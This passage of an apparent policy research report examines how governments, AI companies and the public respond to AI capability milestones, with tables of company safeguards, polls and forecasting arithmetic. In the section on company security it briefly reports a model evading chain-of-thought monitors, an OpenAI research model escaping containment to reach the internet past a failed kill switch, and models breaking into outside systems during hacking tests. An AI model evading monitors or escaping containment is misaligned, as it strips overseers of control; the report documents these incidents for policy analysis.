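California's two laws raise a similar difficulty. SB 813 and AB 1405 set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed them 155 days after Mythos. But legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025. California's governor usually has until the end of September to sign or veto bills passed late in a session, and Newsom had signed another AI bill, SB 53, in September 2025. A forecaster could have seen a good chance of a new California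 AI law in September 2026 without knowing about Mythos, although the model may have helped these two bills pass.

The calendar helped keep Congress from reacting. By September 16, the window for acting before the midterm elections was "essentially shut" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). Senators who wanted quick action tried unanimous consent, which skips the usual steps but fails if one senator objects. An objection blocked Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act in mid-September (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). On September 29, the day of the accord, Senator Ted Cruz objected to Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill just before the pre-election recess (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

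Senators faced disagreements as well as the recess. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar had been negotiating their own bill, and Cruz blamed its delay on the lack of agreement between the parties, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that a draft from Senate negotiators would have let the federal government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws. More weeks in session might not have been enough for senators to settle such differences.

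These dates affect the twelve-month forecast that is still open. Suppose a forecaster gave a 36% chance in April 2026 that Congress would pass a testing law within a year, and assumed the same chance each week. With no law by December 5 and 123 days left, the forecast should have fallen to about 14%. But the chance isn't actually the same each week, because Congress has only a short session left before its term ends on January 3 and pending bills lapse. A forecaster who knows this would probably go below 14%, unless party leaders were already close to a deal.

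### How little one milestone proves

The bank meetings tracked the capability most closely. The capability also prompted the June order, but lobbying and disputes among officials affected the order's date and content. The June 12 directive followed a public release and perhaps a reported loophole, and the accord followed a series of incidents. The European rules and the end of Biden's reporting requirement followed fixed dates, and California's laws came at the usual point in its legislative year.

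This counts against a simple form of milestone-indexed forecast that times every reaction from the same capability. It is more favorable to a forecast limited to what officials can do alone, though even there the evidence is thin. Suppose a forecaster has no idea how often a milestone like Mythos leads to a federal order within 60 days, and so treats every frequency from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After seeing one milestone followed by such an order, the forecaster's best estimate would be 67%, with a 90% range of 22% to 97%.

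If we treat OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 as the milestone for the earlier Executive Order 14110, the lag was 230 days, about four times as long. Only one of the two orders then came within 60 days, which lowers the estimate to 50%, with a range from 14% to 86%. The two orders came from different presidents, and many things besides GPT-4 contributed to Executive Order 14110.

The reactions to Mythos aren't separate tests either, because the same administration issued the order and the directive and arranged the accord, and its experience with each affected the next. OpenAI later introduced GPT-5.5 Cyber, which CSIS describes as having similar capabilities. The June order covered both models at once, so the second company to reach the milestone adds almost no evidence about whether milestones prompt regulation.

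Hindsight also distorts which capabilities count as milestones. Mythos looks like an obvious one now because governments reacted to it. A fair test would list milestones in advance, including scores in mathematics and biology as well as hacking, and count how many drew any official response within a set time. Without the milestones that officials ignored, a forecaster can estimate how quickly governments react when they do, but not how often they react.

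## Do AI companies raise security when a threshold is crossed?

AI companies offer something closer to a fair test, because several have listed their milestones in advance and stated what they will do at each one. Holden Karnofsky calls such promises if-then commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). A developer that makes one is supposed to delay a model if the safeguards aren't ready.

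METR's policy director, Chris Painter, argues in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that people who disagree about the pace of AI can still agree on a promise to raise security once AI reaches a given capability, because anyone who thinks the capability is far off should expect the promise to require nothing for now. Painter has also seen such promises lead companies to hire security staff early, because executives realize that security could one day delay their next model. Some of the reaction can therefore come before the milestone.

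### What the companies promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels for each danger. OpenAI won't deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. A model is Critical at hacking if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

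Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and one for automated research. Anthropic considers the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI starts to advance twice as fast as before and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to fund ambitious security research, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats. The policy also lists more demanding measures that Anthropic thinks every developer should take at that point, but that it doesn't promise to take alone.

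Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its September 2025 version, ties "critical capability levels" to levels of security. The alert thresholds in the testing-law example are early warnings that a model may be close to one of these levels. For a model that has substantially sped up AI progress, the framework recommends roughly the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organization. RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights defines each level by the strongest attacker it should stop:

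1. amateurs
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets
3. criminal gangs and insiders
4. routine operations by the most capable states
5. those states' top-priority operations

Painter notes that people still debate whether a company could hold out for long against a state that was determined to steal its models.

### The record since 2025

The table lists the main cases in which Anthropic or OpenAI said that a threshold had been crossed or might have been. The lag is the time between that statement and the safeguards.

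| Date | Stated trigger | Found, or not ruled out? | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 might help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Not ruled out | "ASL-3" protections: filters on dangerous requests and tighter security for the weights | None |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent might be High in biology | Not ruled out | Extra safeguards at launch | None |
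| February 2026 | An OpenAI model might be High at hacking | OpenAI "treated" it as High | Safeguards against misuse for hacking | None |
| August 7, 2026 | OpenAI's Astra might be Critical at hacking | Not ruled out | Isolation, better protection for the weights, monitoring, a pause in some work | Under a day |
| September 1, 2026 | Astra is Critical at hacking | Found | Release with limited access to its hacking abilities | Most safeguards came first |
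| November 10, 2026 | AI may double the pace of Anthropic's progress | Found, but for future models | Part of the policy takes effect | Unclear |

Companies usually raised security before they were sure a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the full protections for its weapons threshold without finding that a model had crossed it. A forecasting question on whether Anthropic "finds" a crossing would therefore have resolved no, but it would have resolved yes if the wording had been "finds, or cannot rule out".

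The lags are short partly because the company chooses when to announce a crossing. If it finishes its safeguards first, the lag will always be zero, however long the capability has existed. OpenAI described its preparations for High capability in biology in June 2025, a month before the launch in the table. In December 2025, it was already planning as though new models could pose a High risk, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*.

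The length of time a model had to wait is more informative. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had concluded only the night before that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities in Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that by September 1 further tests had confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. Astra had built a chain of attacks that broke out of a well-defended web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI released the model on September 3, 27 days after the first warning.

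This case is the best evidence that a threshold can change what a company does, but the threshold wasn't the only cause. Weeks earlier, OpenAI models other than Astra had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives enough detail to separate some of the effects. The incident led OpenAI to stop models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and to pause some training for two weeks. The threshold added a requirement to monitor Astra whenever it uses tools, in addition to monitoring it in training and tests. OpenAI attributes the wider slowdown to both events, including a hold on its largest planned training run, which it restarted on August 28.

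OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. The monitors read a model's written reasoning, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls that reasoning better than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. So a forecaster could correctly predict that OpenAI would install the safeguards and still be wrong about how well they would work.

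### Did Anthropic cross its research threshold?

Anthropic announced the November case in a filing for its stock market launch. An earlier version of the filing had warned that the company "may imminently meet" the research threshold. On November 10 Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its expected future models and overall rate of progress. But the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, says the model probably hadn't met it (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The two statements are compatible, but a forecasting question about when Anthropic would declare the threshold crossed would have resolved, while one about when a Claude model would cross it would still be open.

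What followed is less clear. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports, citing the *Financial Times*, that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. One measure the policy lists for this threshold was already finished. Anthropic had planned to build an internal system that would find ways around its safeguards better than all the outside participants in its reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a target date of January 1, 2027 for the part covering chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic completed on October 6, five weeks before declaring the threshold met.

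Twenty days after the declaration, on November 30, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a six-week delay to a new model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei wanted better protection against misuse and against unauthorized actions such as hacking. Amodei may extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January. Those reasons would apply to any powerful model, and Johnson doesn't connect them to the research threshold, so it would be wrong to record the 20 days as a response lag.

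News outlets also disagreed about what Anthropic was delaying. Johnson describes a delay to the public release and limits on employees' use of the model, and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in general release. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports a delay to training instead. A question on whether a leading company would "pause training" in 2026 could resolve yes or no depending on which account the resolver used.

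### Promises that change

Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that unilateral promise on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic's reason was that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advances, and the company that stopped would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

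The argument has some precedent. Painter recalls that the earliest proposals for such policies let a developer continue if it believed that AI risk was already intolerable and that stopping would make it worse, provided it warned the authorities and argued for government intervention. Anthropic's current policy keeps part of this. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because its rivals pose similar risks, its board and an independent trust must approve the risk report, and the report must describe what the company did to seek regulation.

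Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

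Neither condition covers a close race with a careless rival. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but a forecaster can't treat that as a promise. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether the conditions are met, since they depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors' unreleased models.

Critics see the change as a retreat. In November 2026, more than 1,000 people signed a statement against Anthropic's conduct (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*), and the organizers' complaints include the February revision. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that commercial pressure tends to defeat voluntary restraint unless someone verifies and enforces the promises.

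*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* objects to thresholds moving as AI approaches them. It proposes that companies act as if they had written their commitments in 2020, when many people might have promised to stop if an AI system appeared to deceive its developers. AI systems have since appeared to do this, and development has continued. But a capability can also look less dangerous once people understand it better. Anthropic gave this reason in October 2024 for changing its threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive on the internet. Reaching the level it had first specified would now trigger more testing instead of stronger safeguards. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a threshold because it understood the risk better or because the threshold was inconvenient.

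Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, and seven of the revisions changed a threshold or the safeguards attached to one. Only the first version lasted a full year. On May 14, 2025, eight days before activating its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers those protections had to stop. It explained that the main danger was large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, which doesn't require stealing the weights. Anthropic then rewrote its research threshold in April and July 2026 before declaring it met in November, so a forecast made in March about "Anthropic's research threshold" was about a different milestone from the one declared met.

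The new policy also relies more on dates. Anthropic has added a roadmap of security and safety goals with target dates, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. It met the only goal discussed here almost three months early, so target dates may suit work that a company controls. They offer less protection if a dangerous capability arrives first.

OpenAI is moving away from thresholds in a different way. In August it announced a revision of its framework, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company considers the existing one outdated for models that can hack on their own. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. This rule would apply to every such run, so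 no one would have to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

### The halt of September 20

Eight days before that proposal, OpenAI had stopped training and testing its most capable models. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), an internal research model had found a gap in the filters around a restricted training environment and gained limited access to the internet, and a kill switch had failed. The halt lasted until October 1. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company has since removed live internet access from frontier training and added a central system that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

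OpenAI halted frontier training because of the escape, on the day it happened, and not because a capability threshold was crossed. It had classed Astra as Critical almost three weeks earlier and let training continue under its new rules. The escape also showed that a company can carry out its promised security measures and still leave a vulnerability, since OpenAI had been tightening the isolation of its research systems since July or August.

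A list of thresholds can leave out an important capability. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, but none of the four thresholds in the company's current policy is about hacking. Someone who forecast Anthropic's behavior only from those thresholds would have missed an important security decision.

### AI 2027's security forecast

Outsiders have also forecast company security by date. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 with a separate security forecast, puts the leading US company at RAND's second security level in early 2026, working toward the third and still far from protection against states. In the scenario, China steals the weights of the company's best model in February 2027.

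The first part is hard to score because no leading company appears to publish an independent rating on RAND's scale, but Anthropic's policy is loosely consistent with it. At the research threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the fourth level, but promises only to pursue research that might lead to unprecedented protection. It declared that threshold met four months later. Anthropic has therefore committed to less than it thinks the industry needs, although its actual security could be better than its promises.

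The scenario places the theft in February 2027, so the forecast can't be scored until March. Todd found that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario. At that pace, a theft due 22 months after publication would happen between April and November 2027, so if none happens in February, that would be only weak evidence against the forecast.

The scenario's security forecast is mainly about theft, while much of OpenAI's security work in 2026 was about stopping models from escaping. Network isolation can help with both, but a company could become much better at containing its models without moving up RAND's scale, which was designed to rate protection against theft. A forecaster should say which kind of security the question covers.

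### Multiplying three chances

Return to the company that promised to move its weights to better-guarded machines within three months of a biological-weapons milestone, and start the clock when the company declares the threshold crossed. A forecaster can estimate the chance that this promise leads to an upgrade by multiplying three probabilities:

P(upgrade) = P(declared) × P(promise stands | declared) × P(done in time | declared and stands)

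The numbers here are purely illustrative.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| The company declares the threshold crossed by the end of 2027 | 50% |
| The promise still stands | 70% |
| The company moves the weights within three months | 80% |
| All three | 28% |

The 28% is a calendar-indexed forecast of a security upgrade by the end of March 2028. The milestone-indexed forecast starts from the declaration, so it leaves out the first step and is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%.

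Forecasters can partly base their estimate for the last step on the record. If Astra is counted once and Anthropic's unclear November case is left out, companies had safeguards ready in all four cases. A forecaster who began by treating every success rate as equally likely, as in the Mythos example, would now estimate 83%, with a 90% range of 55% to 99%. But all four cases come from two large companies that reported on themselves. Painter was told that a developer with 30 employees might have to take all of them off research to meet strict security requirements, so the estimate for a small company should be lower.

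The second probability, that the promise survives, must assume that the company has declared the threshold crossed, because a costly promise is most likely to change when it is about to take effect. Suppose the promise has a 95% chance of surviving if the company never reaches the threshold, but 70% if it does. If the company has a 50% chance of reaching the threshold, the overall chance of survival is 82.5%, and a forecaster who used that figure would get a final forecast of 33% instead of 28%.

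The company also controls the first step, the declaration, and might delay it until the new machines are ready. That would make the last step certain but lower the chance of a declaration by the end of 2027 to, say, 35%. The milestone-indexed forecast would rise from 56% to 70%, making the company look more reliable, but the chance of an upgrade to protect its weights by the end of March 2028 would fall from 28% to about 25%.

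Finally, the company may improve its security for another reason, such as an incident, a new law or an audit under the White House accord. If the chance of this is 25% when the promise doesn't lead to an upgrade, it adds 0.72 × 25% = 18 percentage points, bringing the total chance of better-guarded weights to 46%.

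## Does the public react to capability milestones?

AI Digest (2025), a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. They forecast how far AI would advance by the end of 2025 and how much Americans would care. According to Epoch AI, a research group that helped analyze the results, half of the respondents expected that by 2030 AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

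The forecasting question about the public was based on one that Gallup regularly asks Americans: "What do you think is the most important problem facing the country today?" Forecasters predicted the share of Americans whose answers Gallup would classify as the advancement of computers or technology.

| By the end of 2025 | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
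| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Best score on Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Best score on OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Best score on FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI rates a model at least Medium risk for hacking | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI rates a model at least Medium risk for autonomy | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
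| OpenAI rates a model at least High risk for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI rates a model at least High risk for persuasion | Medium | 40% chance | Unresolved, because OpenAI dropped the category |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans who name technology as the top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

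The benchmark forecasts were about right, apart from Cybench. This was partly luck, because OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through the survey. On FrontierMath, the early forecasts were much too low and the later ones somewhat too high.

AI became about as capable as the respondents expected, and its revenue grew much faster than they expected. But the share of Americans who named technology as the top problem rose by only a quarter of a percentage point, while the median forecast implied a rise of 1.6 points. That rise could be sampling error if Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people a month.

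The forecasts were therefore wrong about the public's reaction, not about the timing of AI progress. A forecast tied to a milestone, such as "2% within three months of AI scoring 40% on FrontierMath", would have failed too. Some of those who forecast more than 5% expected AI to disrupt the job market first, so they may have been wrong about that disruption rather than about how people respond to losing work.

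People who expected fast AI progress did not necessarily expect public alarm. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the group's own staff, who are known for short timelines, did particularly well on the public attention question. Many other respondents had also allowed for a small change. Of the 111 people who gave a valid 80% range for this question, 73% included the outcome in it, compared with 58% for revenue.

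### What forecasters expected for 2026

The AI Futures Project and AI Digest repeated the survey in January 2026 and added a question on whether Americans think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The baseline was YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August 2025 poll in which 25% thought the benefits were greater and 36% thought the drawbacks were, a balance of −11 points. In April 2026, traders on a matching Manifold market, *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, expected opinion to get only slightly worse, with odds that implied a median of about −14 for YouGov's last such poll of the year.

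The market can also resolve using a poll question about whether AI's effects on society are positive or negative. YouGov asked one on November 5 (*Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be...?*, 2026), so the market should be able to resolve, although a December poll would replace that one.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, published separate forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for the share of respondents naming technology as the top problem in December 2026 was 2%, up from 1% a year earlier, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 7%. She also expected optimists about AI to outnumber pessimists by four points, because recent polling by David Shor had put them 4.4 points ahead. Shor's figure was about 15 points more favorable than YouGov's, and that gap was far bigger than the change Manifold's traders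 expected over the whole year.

### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that no milestone would make people agree that advanced AI was near. His essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke seep into a room where students were filling out questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only 38% of the groups. Of the students who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, 10% reported it.

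The students took one another's calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by leaving. He expected AI to produce plenty of warning signs but no such alarm, because people would always be able to argue about what a new capability meant. Even inventors can misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later.

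Others expect a striking enough capability to get the public's attention. The respondents who forecast a sharp rise in public attention for 2025 held a version of this view. Watching a chatbot do part of their own job might alarm people even if they don't believe human-level AI is near.

Opinion polls can test the second view better than the first. If striking capabilities make people take AI more seriously, polls should show concern jumping after one appears. Yudkowsky's argument is harder to test because it is about what people think everyone else believes, and pollsters mostly ask people for their own views. Someone who tells an interviewer that AI is frightening may still stay quiet at work if their colleagues seem calm.

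### Opinion before and after Mythos

The Mythos announcement of April 7, 2026 is a good test because officials reacted to it within days. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out eight days before the announcement, and the pollster repeated one of its questions in September.

In March, 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% thought it would do more good than harm. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found 53% and 34%. The March poll had 1,397 respondents. If the September poll was about as large, chance could produce a difference of nearly four points, so the two-point drop is not evidence of a change. The number of people expecting harm had been growing before Mythos, according to the March release, and then leveled off.

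One objection is that people may not connect an AI system's hacking ability with their daily lives. The Pew Research Center asks a broader question, whether the growing use of AI makes people more concerned or more excited. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, reports that 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited in late June 2026, eleven weeks after the announcement. Pew had also found 52% more concerned in August 2023, so nearly three years of AI progress, including Mythos, seem to have left that figure unchanged.

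Pew's earlier results are the best evidence that the public does react to capability milestones. The share of respondents more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% eight months later. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. Anyone could try ChatGPT, whereas few people had access to Mythos Preview, so perhaps people react to capabilities they can use themselves. But the open letter calling for a six-month pause also came out during those eight months, and Pew's question doesn't distinguish its effect from that of the releases.

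Young adults are an exception to the recent stability. A May 2026 Gallup survey found that 47% of people aged 18 to 29 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier and 27% in 2024 (Gallup, 2026). The survey took place a month after the Mythos announcement, but the previous one was a year earlier, so most of the rise could have happened before the announcement. Worry about jobs is a more likely explanation than worry about hacking. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) links young people's growing concern to fears about work. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of all workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete also rose seven points in a year, to 27%.

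### How mixing pollsters creates a reaction

Three pollsters asked in 2026 whether AI is developing too fast. A Fox News poll in January found that 59% thought so (Draeger, 2026, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*). In May, a month after Mythos, YouGov (2026) found 71%. In late September, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported 64% in a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC.

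The changes in these figures are more likely to come from differences between the polls than from Mythos alarming the country and people then calming down by September, when company leaders themselves were calling for a slowdown. For example, YouGov recruits people who sign up to take surveys, while AP-NORC selects its panel at random.

Republican opinion may really have changed. The share of Republicans who said "too fast" was 68% in May and 54% in September, while the share of Democrats was 77% and 76%. President Trump opposed a slowdown between the two polls, and some Republicans may have followed him. This is only a guess, because the pollster also changed.

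Roser compared five surveys of randomly selected people and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the answers people could choose from. Pew lets people say they are equally concerned and excited. In its survey, 37% chose that answer and 9% chose the positive one. Quinnipiac's question has no middle option, and 34% chose the positive answer. A forecaster who used Quinnipiac for the "before" figure and Pew for the "after" figure would wrongly conclude that positive views had fallen by 25 points.

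### Concern, salience and action

People may express concern about AI when a pollster asks about it, even if the issue has little salience, meaning that it rarely comes to mind unprompted. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When Gallup asked an open question about the country's most important problem in December 2025, about 1% named technology.

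The two figures are compatible, because people can worry about AI and still worry more about something else. In February 2026, Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* reported that 29% named the government or poor leadership as the top problem and 20% named immigration. Even familiar problems can get low percentages. AI Digest notes that in April 2025 only 2% named crime and 1% named taxes, so the survey's median forecast would have put technology level with crime.

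Salience probably matters more to a legislator with limited time. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. A member of Congress who ignores that majority may lose few votes if almost nobody chooses a candidate based on AI policy. It is also unclear which party a worried voter should choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job.

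The clearest signs that the public is acting on its views concern data centers rather than AI models. Seven in ten Americans oppose an AI data center in their area, and 48% of all adults strongly oppose one (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that data centers had become prominent in major midterm races by October. Opponents of a data center have a specific site to contest and a planning hearing where they can object. Yet Quinnipiac's March poll found that Americans were using AI more as their views of it soured.

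A forecast that "the public will react" to a milestone could therefore be right about concern but wrong about the other two. Forecasters who expect a law to follow public alarm should say which of the three they think will lead Congress to pass it.

### A resignation draws more attention than a model

Jacob Coxon, a researcher whose resignation from Anthropic went viral in September 2026, warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*, described a surge in public attention to AI risk. The resignation was not a capability milestone, and nobody could have predicted its date from benchmark scores.

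The effect is hard to isolate, because Astra's release, the Millennium Prize result and the companies' hacking disclosures came in the same month. Still, the pollsters and reporters who explained the public mood pointed to warnings. Quinnipiac's poll release opens with "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", and Ortutay and Sanders mention company leaders who wanted a slowdown. These accounts show what journalists and pollsters thought was important, which may not be what changed people's minds.

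Yudkowsky's analogy of the smoky room helps explain why a resignation might alarm the public more than a milestone does. The students in the room were watching one another, and a person who publicly quits a leading AI company gives everyone else a reason to take the danger seriously. If so, capability could still matter indirectly, by alarming insiders who then alarm the public. The lag between a milestone and the public's reaction would depend on when an insider chose to speak.

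Whether the attention changed opinion is less clear. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a poll from September 18–21, and its headline suggests a real shift. But answers to Quinnipiac's question on harm in daily life barely changed. People may have come to see the risks as more serious without changing their minds about whether AI is good for them personally. We can't tell whether the 73% worried about human survival is an increase without an earlier figure for the same question.

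### Writing a question about public opinion

A forecaster who wants to know whether Google DeepMind's first report of a crossing will alarm the public could ask, "Will the share of US adults who tell Quinnipiac that AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rise by at least seven points from its last poll before the report to its first poll begun 14 to 180 days after the report?"

Both polls come from the same pollster and use the same wording, so a difference in method can't be mistaken for a reaction. The baseline is the last poll before the report, because a fixed target such as 60% might already be out of date if the report came in 2030. The 14-day delay gives people time to hear the news, and the 180-day limit excludes changes that come years later.

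The seven points come from the margin of error. For one AP-NORC poll of 2,140 people, the margin is 2.9 points. For the change between two such polls it is larger by the square root of two:

2.9 × √2 ≈ 4.1 points

A question about a three-point rise would resolve yes about 8% of the time even if nobody had changed their mind. Quinnipiac's polls may be smaller than AP-NORC's, so their margin of error could be nearer five points, which is still below the seven-point threshold. Sampling error can also hide a real rise. If the true rise is exactly seven points, the question has only about a 50% chance of resolving yes.

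Salience is harder to measure because the percentages are small. With 1,000 people in each poll, a rise from 1% to 2% has a margin of error of at least one point, so it could be noise. The 2025 survey reduced this error by averaging four months of Gallup results, a rule set out in Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*. Averaging four months at each end of the comparison halves the margin but hides short bursts of attention. If the share were 0.5% for three months and then jumped to 4% in December, the average would be about 1.4%.

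Forecasts about public opinion can also be scored only if someone runs a poll at the right time. If Quinnipiac asked nothing about AI in the 180 days after the report, a forecasting platform would have to annul the question. Pollsters tend to ask about AI when it is in the news, so questions about milestones that nobody noticed would be the most likely to be annulled, and the remaining questions would make the public look more reactive than it is.

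Polls on a fixed schedule avoid this. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about 1,300 people in February and March, and a similar number in June and July, many of the same questions. The Mythos announcement happened to fall between the two surveys. Regular polls also show how fast opinion was already changing before a milestone. Concern, for example, was already changing before Mythos.

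## What can a decision maker do with these forecasts?

Suppose forecasters give a 20% chance that criminals will use AI to shut down a power grid next year. The forecast may worry energy officials, but it doesn't help them judge whether a new rule, a bigger budget or a deal with another government would lower the risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives this as one reason officials have made little use of forecasts. It recommends asking how an outcome would change under different policies.

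A milestone-indexed forecast doesn't solve the problem on its own, since an official can rarely decide whether AI reaches a milestone. It helps to add a second condition that the official does control. The Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity study did this. In its scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, misuse protections and DNA-order screening cut the median expert's estimate of the annual epidemic risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. The study counted only epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, so the two safeguards together would prevent at least this many deaths a year on average:

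(0.0125 − 0.004) × 100,000 = 850

An official can compare that figure with the cost of the safeguards. The figure doesn't show which of the two safeguards does more good, and the comparison is valid only if the experts estimated the effect of adopting the safeguards, rather than treating their adoption as a sign that the world is more careful in general.

Conditional forecasts can also identify a test result to watch for. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* is about a randomized trial of how much language models help people with laboratory work. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. They also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement.

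fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* gives another argument for the conditional form, which is that officials have to name a goal they could fail to reach. A platform could score a forecast that serious incidents will fall by half within two years of the testing law, but not a forecast that the law will "make AI safer".

### Do officials use forecasts at all?

The best-documented attempt to bring crowd forecasts into government mostly failed. From 2010 to 2020, US intelligence agencies ran a prediction market on their classified network. About 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than the predictions in ordinary intelligence reports. Yet one insider estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited the market.

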